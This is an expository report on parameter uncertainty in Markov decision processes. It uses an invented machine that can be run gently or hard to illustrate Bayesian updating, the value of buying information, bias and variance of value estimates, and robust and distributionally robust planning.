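# Parameter uncertainty in Markov decision processes and paying for information before exploring

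## The decision problem and a machine that may break

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of repeated choice, in which each choice brings some reward now and also affects the situation in which the next choice is made. Operations researchers took up such models in the late 1940s and 1950s, often to manage inventories. How much stock to order this month depends on current stock, and next month's stock depends on that order and on unpredictable customer demand. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) singles out books by Richard Bellman (1957) and Ronald Howard (1960) as important to the field's early growth. The same model now underlies reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from experience.

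The model has five parts. The states are the situations the decision-maker can be in, and the actions are the choices available. For each state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of moving to each possible next state, and rewards give the payoff for that step. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now counts as γ to the power t. The model is called "Markov" because the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Earlier history has no further effect unless the modeller has included it in the state.

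People usually read γ as impatience, but for calculation it is easier to read it as the probability that the business stays open after each step. With probability 1 − γ, it closes and earns nothing from then on. Grand-Clément traces this reading to the original models of the 1950s. With γ = 0.9, the business has a one in ten chance of closing after each step, so it lasts ten steps on average.

A policy is a rule for picking actions. In general the rule may take account of everything that has happened so far, and may even involve rolling dice, but the simplest kind attaches one fixed action to each state. The value of a policy in a state is the sum of discounted rewards that it will collect from there on, averaged over all the ways in which chance could fall. The best achievable value, V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation:

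V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the expected reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state.

With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, even though V appears on both sides. The proof also shows how to compute it. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses for V shrinks the gap between them by at least the factor γ, so one can start from any guess and repeat. At γ = 0.9, twenty-two rounds cut the error to less than a tenth of its initial size. The same theorem guarantees that some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal from every starting point, and neither memory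 nor randomization can improve on it. All of this assumes that the decision-maker knows the transition probabilities and the rewards.

### A machine with two speeds

This report uses a small invented example to illustrate the definitions and each new method. A machine is either working or broken. In each period, its owner can run a working machine gently, which earns 6 and never breaks it, or hard, which earns 10 and breaks it with probability p at the end of the period. A broken machine earns 0, and the owner cannot repair or replace it. A state like this is called a trap because the decision-maker cannot get back from it to good outcomes. The discount factor is 0.9.

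Suppose first that the owner knows p. Since some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal, there are only two candidates: always gentle and always hard. Gentle running earns 6 and leaves the machine as it was, so its value satisfies V = 6 + 0.9V, which gives V = 60. Hard running earns 10, and the machine survives with probability 1 − p:

V = 10 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × V, and therefore V = 10 / (0.1 + 0.9p)

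The denominator is the chance that the income stops in any given period, either because the business closes (0.1) or because it stays open (0.9) and the machine breaks (p).

Now let there be two types of machine. Sturdy ones have p = 0.02 and fragile ones p = 0.2.

| Policy | Sturdy (p = 0.02) | Fragile (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Always gentle | 60 | 60 |
| Always hard | 84.75 | 35.71 |

Setting 10 / (0.1 + 0.9p) equal to 60 gives the break-even point, p = 2/27, or about 0.074. Considering a single period gives the same number. Running hard for one period earns 4 extra but has probability p of losing a future worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, so the expected loss equals the gain when 54p = 4. A sturdy machine should therefore run hard and a fragile one gently. The two possible mistakes are almost equally bad, since running a sturdy machine gently forgoes 24.75 and running a fragile one hard loses 24.29.

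The owner, though, has one machine and does not know whether it is sturdy or fragile. The two types are equally likely and look alike.

### Chance and parameter uncertainty

An owner who knew that p was 0.02 still could not know when the machine would break. This uncertainty comes from chance in the outcomes, and the MDP already handles it by averaging over them. Not knowing whether p is 0.02 or 0.2 is parameter uncertainty, because part of the model itself is unknown. Statisticians often call the first kind aleatory and the second epistemic. More evidence can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

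A sturdy machine and a fragile one are hard to tell apart in a single run. Over ten periods of hard running, a sturdy machine has about an 18 per cent chance of breaking and a fragile one has about an 11 per cent chance of surviving, so neither outcome proves which type the machine is.

Memory is useless to a policy when the probabilities are known, but parameter uncertainty changes this. The record of past periods then carries information about the parameters, and a policy that uses it can beat every policy that ignores it. Grand-Clément demonstrates this with a three-state example in which the first move reveals which of two models is true. The machine's owner, however, learns nothing about p from running the machine gently, no matter for how long, because gentle running never breaks a machine of either type.

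Delage and Mannor (2007), in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, write that modellers usually estimate a real model's parameters from data, learn them from experience or set them by hand. For the machine, the parameters could come from a maintenance log, some trial periods or an engineer's judgement. Simulators are another source. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that practitioners often have a program that can generate sample runs of a system even when nobody can write down its transition probabilities. Running the program more often reduces the sampling error but doesn't correct the programmers' mistakes about the system.

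Solving the Bellman equation with estimated transition probabilities can give a policy that does well under the estimates but may not do well under other probabilities, even nearby ones. Grand-Clément attributes this to the complicated way values depend on the transition probabilities. The machine shows a mild form of this dependence. If p rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the value of hard running falls by more than 11, from 84.75 to 73.53. The same increase starting from 0.2 lowers the value by only about 2.

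### From Silver's mice to paying for information

Edward Silver, who wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT under Howard, took up the problem in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963). He observed that practically every application until then had assumed exact knowledge of the parameters, which he thought "a very debatable assumption". In his Bayesian approach, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible parameter values, and uses Bayes' rule to update it as observations come in. The updated distribution is called the posterior. According to *Robust Remanufacturing Planning with Parameter Uncertainty* (2021), this was the first Bayesian treatment of the subject.

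One of Silver's set-ups, which he called a multi-matrix process, has the same structure as the sturdy or fragile machine. One of several fully specified sets of transition probabilities governs the system, and the analyst has only a probability for each set. He illustrates it with a game that uses two identical-looking white mice and two connected cages. The first mouse stays in cage 1 with probability 0.1 and crosses back from cage 2 with probability 0.7. For the second mouse, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. The owner has put the first mouse in with probability 0.8, and the player then watches six transitions: two stays in cage 1, two crossings to cage 2 and two crossings back.

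The first mouse would produce a given sequence of this kind with probability 0.1² × 0.9² × 0.7², about 0.004, and the second with probability 0.5² × 0.5² × 0.4², which is 0.01. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a posterior of about 0.61 for the first mouse. Silver's report gives 0.137, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. This error reverses the decision about whether to keep playing. Playing costs $3.60 per period and brings in on average $4.67 with the first mouse and $3.11 with the second. Before the six transitions, the player expects to gain 76 cents a period. Afterward, he still expects to gain about 47 cents if the posterior is 0.61, so he should continue, whereas at 0.137 he would expect to lose 28 cents and should quit.

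Silver's other innovation was the option of "buying observations" before deciding whether to use a process at all. In one example, two friends, Pierre and Louie, are considering a five-day fishing trip. The trip costs $40 a day and is worth $60 on a sunny day and $20 on a rainy one. They are sure that rain follows a sunny day with probability 0.9. They are unsure how likely sun is after a rainy day, and their prior for that probability has a mean of 0.9. For 20 cents, the weather bureau will tell them what the weather was on the day after one particular rainy day.

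Without the information, the trip has an expected loss of 27 cents, so they would stay at home and get zero. If they buy the information, there is a 0.9 chance they learn that sun followed. The trip then has an expected gain of about 28 cents, and they go. If they learn that rain followed, the trip has an expected loss of $5.23, and they stay at home. The information is therefore worth 0.9 × $0.276, or just under 25 cents, which leaves them about 5 cents ahead after the fee.

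The profit is tiny, but the observation has value because it can change what the friends do. Silver admits that he at first overlooked this and worked through a case in which the observations could not affect the decision. The expected revenue was the same with them as without.

Silver's decision problems were narrower than an MDP, however. Pierre and Louie choose whether to go, but they have no further actions to choose as the weather changes from day to day. Silver mentioned the full problem, with uncertain probabilities and a choice of action in every state, but judged its analysis "quite formidable" and left it to later research.

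Others took it up within a decade. Osgood (1972) tried to solve it in a report for the US Air Force, noting that Howard's solution required perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities and rewards. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, used both a Bayesian approach and a game in which the planner chooses a policy and nature then chooses the probabilities that make the planner's return as low as possible (max-min) or as high as possible (max-max). The solutions to the two games also give lower and upper bounds on the expected return, which help with the Bayesian calculation. In *Markov decision processes with imprecise transition probabilities* (1994), White and Eldeib let the planner describe what is known with linear inequalities, such as "p lies between 0.01 and 0.25", a form that suits statistical confidence limits. Such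 descriptions became usual in the early worst-case work because they lead to practical algorithms, as *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) explains.

Delage and Mannor revived the idea of paying for knowledge and applied it to MDPs proper. Most of their paper concerns a percentile criterion, which measures a policy by the return it reaches with a chosen level of confidence. They also propose an exploration strategy for cases where the planner can spend money, time or computation to reduce uncertainty about the parameters. This extends the example of Louie's 20 cents to problems that may have hundreds of unknown probabilities, where the planner has to choose which ones to spend on.

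### Three things the owner can do

The owner of the machine can plan with what she knows, which is two candidate values of p and a probability for each. She can look for a policy that does well on average, or one that does tolerably even if the machine is fragile. This takes only thought, but it doesn't reduce her uncertainty about p.

The machine's owner can learn by acting, as in reinforcement learning. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe an online shop that does not know how customers will respond to its suggestions. The shop can keep showing whichever product looks most profitable so far, or try others that may do worse today but provide information it can use later. They call this the dilemma of exploration and exploitation. A poor suggestion loses the shop one sale, and it can try again with the next customer. The machine's owner has to run the machine hard to explore, and if it turns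 out to be fragile, she can lose her income for good.

Or she can buy information first. She might pay a laboratory a fixed price per test, called the query cost, to run another machine of the same type hard for a period and report whether it broke. The tests don't put her own machine at risk. Whether they are worth their price depends on how likely the results are to change what she does, and on the 24 or 25 units of value she would lose by choosing the wrong speed.

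## Estimate the parameters and find out how much the errors matter

Suppose the machine's owner finds a maintenance log that covers 20 periods in which machines of the same type as hers ran hard, and records one break. The obvious estimate of p is 1/20, or 0.05. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate because it is the value of p that makes the log most probable.

The same method works for a whole MDP. For each state s and action a, N(s, a) is the number of recorded uses of a in s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those uses that led to next state s′. The estimate of P(s′ | s, a) is N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a), and the estimate of the reward is the average payoff recorded for a in s. The nominal model is the MDP we get by treating all these estimates as true.

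Counts are least reliable for rare events. If the log had shown no breaks, the estimate of p would be 0, and hard running would appear to be worth 100, the value of a machine that never breaks. In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) treat any transition missing from the data as impossible. They acknowledge that this adds a bias their formulas leave out.

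### From counts to a posterior or an interval

A Bayesian analyst avoids the zero by starting from a prior. The usual choice for transition probabilities is the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. It has one positive number α_j for each possible next state j, and its density is proportional to the product of the terms p_j^(α_j − 1). Its attraction is the update rule. If the data contain N_j transitions to state j, the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with α_j + N_j in place of α_j. The prior therefore works like a set of imaginary transitions added to the real ones. Writing α₀ for the sum of the α_j and N for the total count, the posterior mean and variance are:

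m_j = (α_j + N_j) / (α₀ + N), with variance m_j × (1 − m_j) / (α₀ + N + 1)

For the machine, setting both numbers to 1 makes every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible at the start. After one break and 19 survivals, the numbers become 2 and 20, which gives p a posterior mean of 2/22, or 0.091, and a standard deviation of 0.06. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that a prior softens the effect of a small data set but slows convergence when the data are right.

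Hard running is worth 68.97 at p = 0.05 and 55 at p = 0.091, while gentle running is worth 60, so two reasonable estimates from the same log lead to opposite decisions. An owner who was sure that p was either 0.02 or 0.2 would use that prior instead, and the log would raise her probability that the machine is sturdy from 0.5 to 0.83.

A confidence interval doesn't need a prior. The lower end of the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for p is the value at which one or more breaks in 20 periods would have a 2.5 per cent chance, and the upper end is the value at which one or fewer would have that chance. For this log, the interval is 0.001 to 0.249, so hard running could be worth anything from 99 down to 31.

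Intervals for a large model have to be wider still. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard method. To keep the probability that any interval is wrong to at most δ, it divides δ equally among the unknown transition probabilities. If p were one of a thousand such probabilities and δ were 5 per cent, its upper limit would rise from 0.25 to 0.49. If a state and action have no data, their transition probabilities get the interval from 0 to 1.

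### How an error in one row spreads

The transition matrix P of a fixed policy has a row for each state, which lists the probabilities of the next states. If R is the list of expected rewards, the Bellman equation for that policy becomes V = R + γPV, and its solution is:

V = X R, where X = (I − γP)⁻¹ = I + γP + γ²P² + …

Here I is the identity matrix. The series shows that the entry X(i, s) of the inverse is the expected discounted number of visits to state s, starting from state i. Each row of X adds up to 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9.

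Now let the estimates for one row s be wrong by amounts d_j, which must sum to zero because the probabilities in the row sum to 1. If the rewards and all other rows are right, the resulting error in the value of state i is exactly:

V̂(i) − V(i) = γ × X(i, s) × Σ d_j V̂(j)

The hats mark values computed with the wrong row. The sum measures how much better or worse the next state looks on average because of the error, and X(i, s) counts how often the policy will use that row. A mistake about a state the policy never reaches has no effect. For example, gentle running is worth 60 whatever the owner believes about p.

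For a sturdy machine run hard, X is 1/0.118, or 8.47 visits. Overestimating p by 0.02 moves that much probability from a working machine, now valued at 73.53, to a broken one valued at 0. This lowers the value by 1.47 per visit, and 0.9 × 8.47 × 1.47 gives the drop of about 11.2 already noted.

A longer horizon raises both factors, because the policy uses the row more often and more future income depends on the misjudged state. With γ = 0.99, the same mistake lowers the value of hard running from 336 to 202, a loss of 40 per cent instead of 13.

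Mastin and Jaillet, in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this into a general guarantee. Let rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and let the absolute errors in every row sum to at most 2k. Someone who plans with the estimates then loses, compared with the best policy, at most:

2 × R_max × γ × k / [(1 − γ) × (1 − γ(1 − k))]

For small k the bound is close to 2 × R_max × γ × k / (1 − γ)², so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by 110. It allows for the most damaging arrangement of errors and can be very loose. If an owner plans with p = 0.11 when the truth is 0.02, k is 0.09 and the bound is 89.5, but she would lose only 24.75 by running the machine gently.

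### Why the average parameter gives the wrong value

Before the log turned up, the owner thought p was equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.2, so her mean estimate was 0.11. In a nominal model with this estimate, hard running is worth 10 / 0.199 = 50.25. But the machine is either sturdy, with p = 0.02, or fragile, with p = 0.2. Hard running is worth 84.75 if it is sturdy and 35.71 if it is fragile, and the average of those values is 60.23.

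The gap of almost 10 arises because the value function is curved. As p rises, the value of running the machine hard falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A machine with p = 0.02 is worth 34.50 more than one with p = 0.11, while a machine with p = 0.20 is worth only 14.54 less. The curve has this shape because of how survival depends on p over many periods. If the owner runs the machine hard for 20 periods and the business stays open, a sturdy machine survives with probability 0.67 and a fragile one with probability 0.01, an average of 0.34. A machine with p = 0.11 would survive with probability 0.10, so the nominal model leaves out most of the income from machines that last.

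Averaging the values reverses the choice, since gentle running beats hard running by 9.75 in the nominal model but loses by 0.23 on average. The margin is tiny, and someone who cares about more than the average may well refuse a gamble with an even chance of ending at 35.71. But an owner who wants the highest expected value should average the values over the posterior, rather than put the average parameter into the model.

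The curve can also bend the other way. If a broken machine had an unknown chance of repair in each period, its value would rise quickly with that chance and then level off, so the nominal model would overstate the machine's value.

### Bias and variance in larger models

Nobody can draw this curve for a model with hundreds of unknown probabilities. Mannor and colleagues approximate its effect for any fixed policy. They write the estimated matrix as P + Δ, where Δ holds the errors, and expand the inverse:

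(I − γ(P + Δ))⁻¹ = X + γXΔX + γ²XΔXΔX + …

On average over possible data sets, Δ is zero, so the term with a single Δ vanishes. The term with two does not, because an error multiplied by itself is never negative. Dropping everything beyond it gives:

average of V̂ ≈ V + γ²XQV + γXB

The matrix Q combines the covariances of the errors within each row with the visit counts in X. B appears because miscounted transitions also distort the estimated rewards. When the policy uses one fixed action per state, the variance formula has a simple reading:

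variance of V̂(i) ≈ Σ X(i, s)² × σ²(s) / N(s)

N(s) is the number of recorded transitions from s under the policy's action, and σ²(s) is the variance, over a single step from s, of the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. A state contributes most when the policy visits it often, the value of the outcome varies widely from one step to another, and the data on it are scarce.

The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the standard deviation in proportion to 1/√N, so with plenty of data the standard deviation is much larger than the bias. With 500 test periods on a sturdy machine, the formulas give a standard deviation of 4.0 and a bias of 0.19. With 50,000 test periods, they give 0.40 and 0.002.

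These formulas treat the true parameters as fixed and the data as random. In an online companion, Mannor and colleagues derive almost identical formulas for a Bayesian, who treats the data as fixed and the true parameters as uncertain. For a fixed p, curvature makes the estimated value of hard running too high on average across data sets. For a fixed posterior, however, it makes the value at the mean estimate too low compared with the posterior average, as the owner found.

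The formula stops after two terms of a series. *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), an earlier paper by the same group, gives a condition under which the later terms shrink towards zero. They do if the absolute errors in each row sum to less than (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and only 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The owner's uncertainty of 0.09 in either direction changes two entries of the row, so the errors sum to 0.18, which exceeds both limits. The series still converges for her machine, but slowly. The second-order correction raises the value of hard running from 50.25 to 58.58, and the next two nonzero corrections raise it to 59.96 and then 60.18. An owner who stopped at the second-order formula would still choose gentle running.

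The formulas did much better on real data. Mannor and colleagues had records of 1.72 million customers of a mail-order clothing company, which chose at each mailing date who would get a catalogue. Their model had 64 states, based on the recency, frequency and monetary value of a customer's purchases. They split the 164 million recorded transitions into 250 parts and estimated the value of the company's existing policy separately from each, with γ = 0.98. The estimate from the full data was $28.54 per customer. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, so the bias was negligible. Their standard deviation was $0.97, even though each part held about 657,000 observations and the typical error in a transition probability was below 0.001.

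The true figure fell within one predicted standard deviation about 68 per cent of the time and within two about 95 per cent, as expected for a normal distribution. At γ = 0.996 these shares dropped to 63 and 92 per cent. In a companion test with larger parts, the standard deviation stayed near 3.5 per cent of the value for every γ from 0.5 to 0.98 and rose to 5.3 per cent at 0.996. A long horizon magnified the errors in this model far less than the worst-case bound allows.

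The experimenters shuffled individual transitions instead of keeping each customer's history together. This favoured the formulas, because it guaranteed that the data came from a Markov process. In the 2004 paper they had kept the histories whole, and the predictions fitted less well. They attributed this to the customers' behaviour, which did not come from a "real" Markov process.

Error estimates can also go wrong when a planner computes values by simulation. *Consistent Variance Estimation for Q-Function Estimators in Finite-Horizon MDP Tree Search* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and averages their returns. The usual error formula treats these returns as independent. But all the simulations that pass through a given next state use the same estimate of its value, so an error in that estimate affects them all. As simulations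 of the current action accumulate, the variance given by the usual formula shrinks to zero, while the real variance stays above zero until the planner also improves the later estimates. Carrying the variance back period by period corrected this and improved two search methods on an inventory problem and a kidney-exchange problem.

### The best-looking policy looks too good

All the formulas above assume that the policy was fixed before anyone looked at the data. Choosing a policy because its estimated value is high adds another bias, this one upward. Mannor and colleagues illustrate it with two actions that both have a mean reward of zero. Sampling errors make one of them look better, and the higher of the two estimates is above zero on average. With 100 samples of each action and rewards whose standard deviation is 1, the higher estimate averages 0.056.

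Suppose the machine is fragile, and the owner relies on only five test periods and the maximum likelihood estimate. With probability 0.33 she sees no break, estimates p as 0 and runs the machine hard, expecting 100 but getting 35.71. Otherwise she sees at least one break, runs it gently and gets the 60 she expects. On average she expects 73.1 but receives 52.0, less than the 60 she would get by always running it gently. Underestimates of the value of hard running cannot offset the overestimates, because they lead her to run the machine gently.

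For the catalogue company, optimising on 1 per cent of the data overstated the value of the chosen policy by about $2.10, or 6.3 per cent of the true optimum of $33.59. That overstatement was about two-fifths of the real gain available over the existing policy, which was about $5. With 20 per cent of the data, the overstatement averaged 1.6 per cent, and the chosen policy fell 0.9 per cent short of the best one.

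Choosing the policy with one part of the data and evaluating it with another corrects the overstatement of its value. Errors in the second part didn't influence the choice, so they don't systematically raise the estimated value. Splitting the data doesn't improve the policy, which is still based on imperfect estimates and now on less data. The correction also fails if the estimates from both parts share a mistake, such as a wrong assumption about the form of the probabilities.

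### When transitions share a parameter

The methods so far estimate each transition probability from its own data, but in many systems a few hidden quantities determine hundreds of these probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that receives its commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance that a command arrives is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. The weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the position and are known, while the reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown but the same everywhere.

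If two transitions have exactly the same formula, an analyst can pool their counts. Schnitzer and colleagues do this first, then compute a confidence interval for each distinct formula and keep only the values of θ₁ and θ₂ that satisfy all the intervals. As an invented example, suppose the success probability is θ₁ at one position, with an interval of 0.8 to 0.9, and the average of θ₁ and θ₂ at another, with an interval of 0.6 to 0.7. Then θ₂ must lie between 0.3 and 0.6. If the success probability at a third position depends on θ₂ alone, the rover has useful limits on it without having been there.

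The same guarantee holds for the remaining region. With probability at least 1 − δ, the original intervals are all correct, so the true parameters satisfy all of them and lie in the region. The lowest value that a policy reaches anywhere in the region is then a lower limit on its true value.

Finding the best policy for that region exactly is computationally intractable in general, because all the transition probabilities vary together. Instead, one can find the lowest and highest values that each formula takes within the region and use these as new, narrower intervals. This loses some precision, but the intervals still contain the true model. The next section covers planning with such uncertainty sets.

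Schnitzer and colleagues measured the gain by drawing 100,000 simulated runs from each of several known models and computing limits, at 99.9 per cent confidence, on the value of the truly optimal policy. The separate intervals in this comparison already used pooled counts.

| Test problem | Separate intervals | Narrowed by shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, smallest version | 0.67 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
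| Betting game, smallest version | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Engagement, smallest version | 38.4 to 49.3 | 39.8 to 45 |
| Mars rover, smallest version | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Glider, largest version | 66.4 to 35,254 | 75.6 to 76 |

With separate intervals, the analysis could not rule out that the rover was certain to fail. Sharing parameters put its chance of success near one half and took 115 seconds instead of 92. The gain was modest for the engagement problem. On the largest version of another betting problem, with 185,209 distinct formulas, the method did not finish within its two-hour limit. A less computationally demanding variant, which keeps only a separate range for each hidden parameter, finished that problem but sometimes did worse than not sharing parameters. The variant's upper limit on the engagement problem was 5,422.

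All these tests used models in which the assumed formulas were correct. If the formulas are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Sometimes the region is then empty, meaning that no parameter values satisfy all the intervals. An empty region occurs with probability at most δ when the formulas are correct, so it is evidence against them.

But pooling can hide such a conflict. Suppose the owner's log had mixed equal numbers of hard periods from sturdy and fragile machines. Separate counts for the two types would eventually give intervals around 0.02 and 0.2 that do not overlap. The pooled counts would instead give an ever narrower interval around 0.11, which is wrong for every machine in the log.

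## Plan for the worst plausible model

An owner who does not know p exactly can still choose the way of running the machine that does best if p is as bad as the evidence allows. The values of p she cannot rule out form the uncertainty set, and a robust policy maximises value under the worst model in that set. Suppose the set contains every p from 0.02 to 0.2. Always running hard then guarantees only 35.71, its value at p = 0.2, while running gently is worth 60 at every p, so the robust policy is to run the machine gently. Both figures are averages over chance, so an unlucky run could still return less than the guaranteed value.

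### A game against nature

In Satia and Lave's max-min game of 1973, nature already answered the planner's policy with the worst possible probabilities. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gave it the form on which later work on robust MDPs builds. If U(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities for action a in state s, the best guaranteed value satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

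V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × V(s′) ]

The only change from the ordinary equation is the minimisation. In *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), the report behind his article, Iyengar proves that the familiar results still hold. Each round of calculation shrinks the error by at least the factor γ, the equation has exactly one solution, and with finitely many actions, some policy with one fixed action per state is optimal. Unknown rewards add no difficulty if they can vary independently, because the worst case is then the lowest possible value of each reward.

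For the working machine, the worst value of p is always 0.2 when the owner runs it hard, so the equation becomes V = max(6 + 0.9V, 10 + 0.72V). Starting from V = 0, the first three rounds give 10, 17.2 and 22.4, all from running hard. In the fourth round, running gently becomes better, 26.15 to 26.12, and it remains better as V climbs to 60. The early rounds apply to a business that is certain to close soon. With three periods or fewer left, even a cautious owner should run the machine hard, because she has little future income to lose.

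The game lets nature pick a new p every period, although a real machine's p presumably stays the same. Iyengar proves that this makes no difference for a policy with one fixed action per state, because nature's best reply to such a policy is to use the same probabilities every time. He adds that if the probabilities cannot change, the planner can do better than a fixed policy by adapting to what she sees. But adapting cannot raise the machine owner's guarantee, because no policy is worth more than 60 if p is 0.2. This also limits what a worst-case planner would pay for information.

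The order of moves doesn't matter either, as Nilim and El Ghaoui show in a shorter conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. If nature had to announce p first, it could announce 0.2, and the owner would run the machine gently and get the same 60.

### Rectangularity

These results require rectangularity, which means that the probabilities for one state and action don't restrict which probabilities are possible for other states and actions or at later times. If one unknown probability can lie anywhere in one interval and a second anywhere in another, the possible pairs fill a rectangle. Iyengar took the idea from the economists Epstein and Schneider.

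Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because the transition probabilities for one state and action don't restrict those for any other. Once the planner has a value for every next state, it can find the worst case for each state and action separately.

The worst-case probabilities for different states may not be possible together. In an invented variant of the machine example, the machine alternates between day and night shifts. The owner knows that hard running can break it in only one of the two shifts, with probability 0.1 each time, but she doesn't know which. If the first shift is by day, always running hard is worth 66.79 when the day shift is the dangerous one and 70.11 when the night shift is, while gentle running is worth 60. A rectangular set that contains both possibilities must also contain a model in which both shifts are dangerous, and there hard running is worth only 52.63.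 Solving the robust Bellman equation therefore leads to gentle running, even though the owner knows that her machine isn't dangerous in both shifts.

If the planner keeps the link between the shifts, the convenient theorems no longer apply. The best policy may then involve chance. If the owner decides at the start, with a probability of about 0.12, to run gently by day and hard by night, and otherwise always runs hard, her guarantee rises from 66.79 to about 68.3. Memory can help too, as in Grand-Clément's three-state example. The worst-case parameters for the day depend on those for the night, so the planner can't work backwards one state at a time, and the general problem is computationally intractable for large models. Some weaker conditions keep it manageable, such as allowing links between the actions within a state but not between states.

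The link between fixed and changing probabilities also depends on this assumption. *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li and Shapiro, 2023) examines its role in connecting the game with a static version, in which nature commits to one model. Nilim and El Ghaoui found the static version attractive for statistics, because confidence sets are much easier to build for fixed probabilities, but it appeared hard to solve over a finite number of periods. They build the set as if the probabilities were fixed and then let nature vary them within it. This is overly cautious, but with discounting the excess shrinks geometrically as the horizon grows.

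### One minimisation by hand

An interval MDP gives each unknown transition probability a lower and an upper limit. With two outcomes, the worst plausible model sets the probability of the bad one to its upper limit. With more than two outcomes, finding the worst model also requires keeping the sum of the probabilities at 1.

Suppose a machine can be good, worn or broken after the next period, and the planner currently values those states at 60, 40 and 0.

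| Next state | Value | Limits | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Worn | 40 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Broken | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.2 |

Nature first gives every state its lower limit, which uses up 0.65 of the probability. It then hands out the remaining 0.35, starting with the worst state. "Broken" gets 0.15, which brings it to its upper limit. "Worn" gets the other 0.20, so "good" stays at its lower limit. The expected value of the next state is then 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 42. Handing out the 0.35 from the best state downwards would give 54, the highest expected value the intervals allow.

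The same method works for a thousand next states. The planner sorts them by value once per round and uses that order for every action. Sets with curved boundaries need more work, but for some of them Nilim and El Ghaoui reduce the minimisation to a search over a single number. They conclude that robustness requires practically no extra computation.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

Critics object mainly to the policies. *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) says that robust MDPs are often conservative because they optimise only for the worst case, without considering how likely it is. The maintenance log raised the owner's probability that her machine is sturdy to 0.83, which makes hard running worth about 76 on average. But as long as 0.2 stays in the uncertainty set, the robust policy still yields only 60, and would do so even if she were 99 per cent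 sure that the machine was sturdy.

One reply is to use a tighter set. Nilim and El Ghaoui argue that intervals can describe statistical uncertainty very poorly, because nature may push many probabilities to their bad ends at once, a combination that the data may make very unlikely. They prefer a set that judges all the probabilities in a row together. If f_j is the observed frequency of next state j, the set contains every list of probabilities p for which

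Σ f_j × log(f_j / p_j) ≤ a chosen limit

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p matches the frequencies and grows as p makes the data less likely. The chi-squared distribution gives an approximate limit for any confidence level.

For example, suppose there are ten possible next states with values 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and each is observed 10 times in 100 trials. The estimated mean is 45. If each probability has its own interval, and the intervals are jointly right about 95 per cent of the time, the worst-case mean is 24. With a Kullback–Leibler set at the same confidence, it is 33. The Kullback–Leibler set doesn't help the machine's owner, because her machine has only two possible next states, so any such set is just another interval for p.

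A second reply is to say how likely the bad values are, without committing to a full posterior. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) uses nested sets of parameter values, each with its own confidence level. The planner then maximises expected value under the worst probability distribution consistent with those levels. Suppose the owner is sure that p is at most 0.2 and at least 90 per cent sure that it is at most 0.05. The worst distribution then puts probability 0.9 on 0.05 and 0.1 on 0.2. Under it, hard running is worth 0.9 × 68.97 + 0.1 × 35.71, or 65.6, which beats gentle running. The two would break even if she were only 73 per cent sure that p is at most 0.05.

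Xu and Mannor show that their problem reduces to a standard robust MDP with a single uncertainty set, so under mild conditions it is in principle no harder to solve than a standard one. But the planner has to justify the confidence levels as well as the sets. If the owner's 90 per cent confidence level should really be 50 per cent, running hard is worth as little as 52.3.

### Sets that shrink as data arrive

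Planning for the worst case also sacrifices less performance if the planner becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that alternates between planning and collecting data. The program starts with a list of possible transitions and an interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999 for each unknown probability. At each stage, it computes a robust policy and that policy's worst-case performance. If the user isn't satisfied, the program gathers more runs and updates the intervals. The user can stop at any point and take the latest robust policy.

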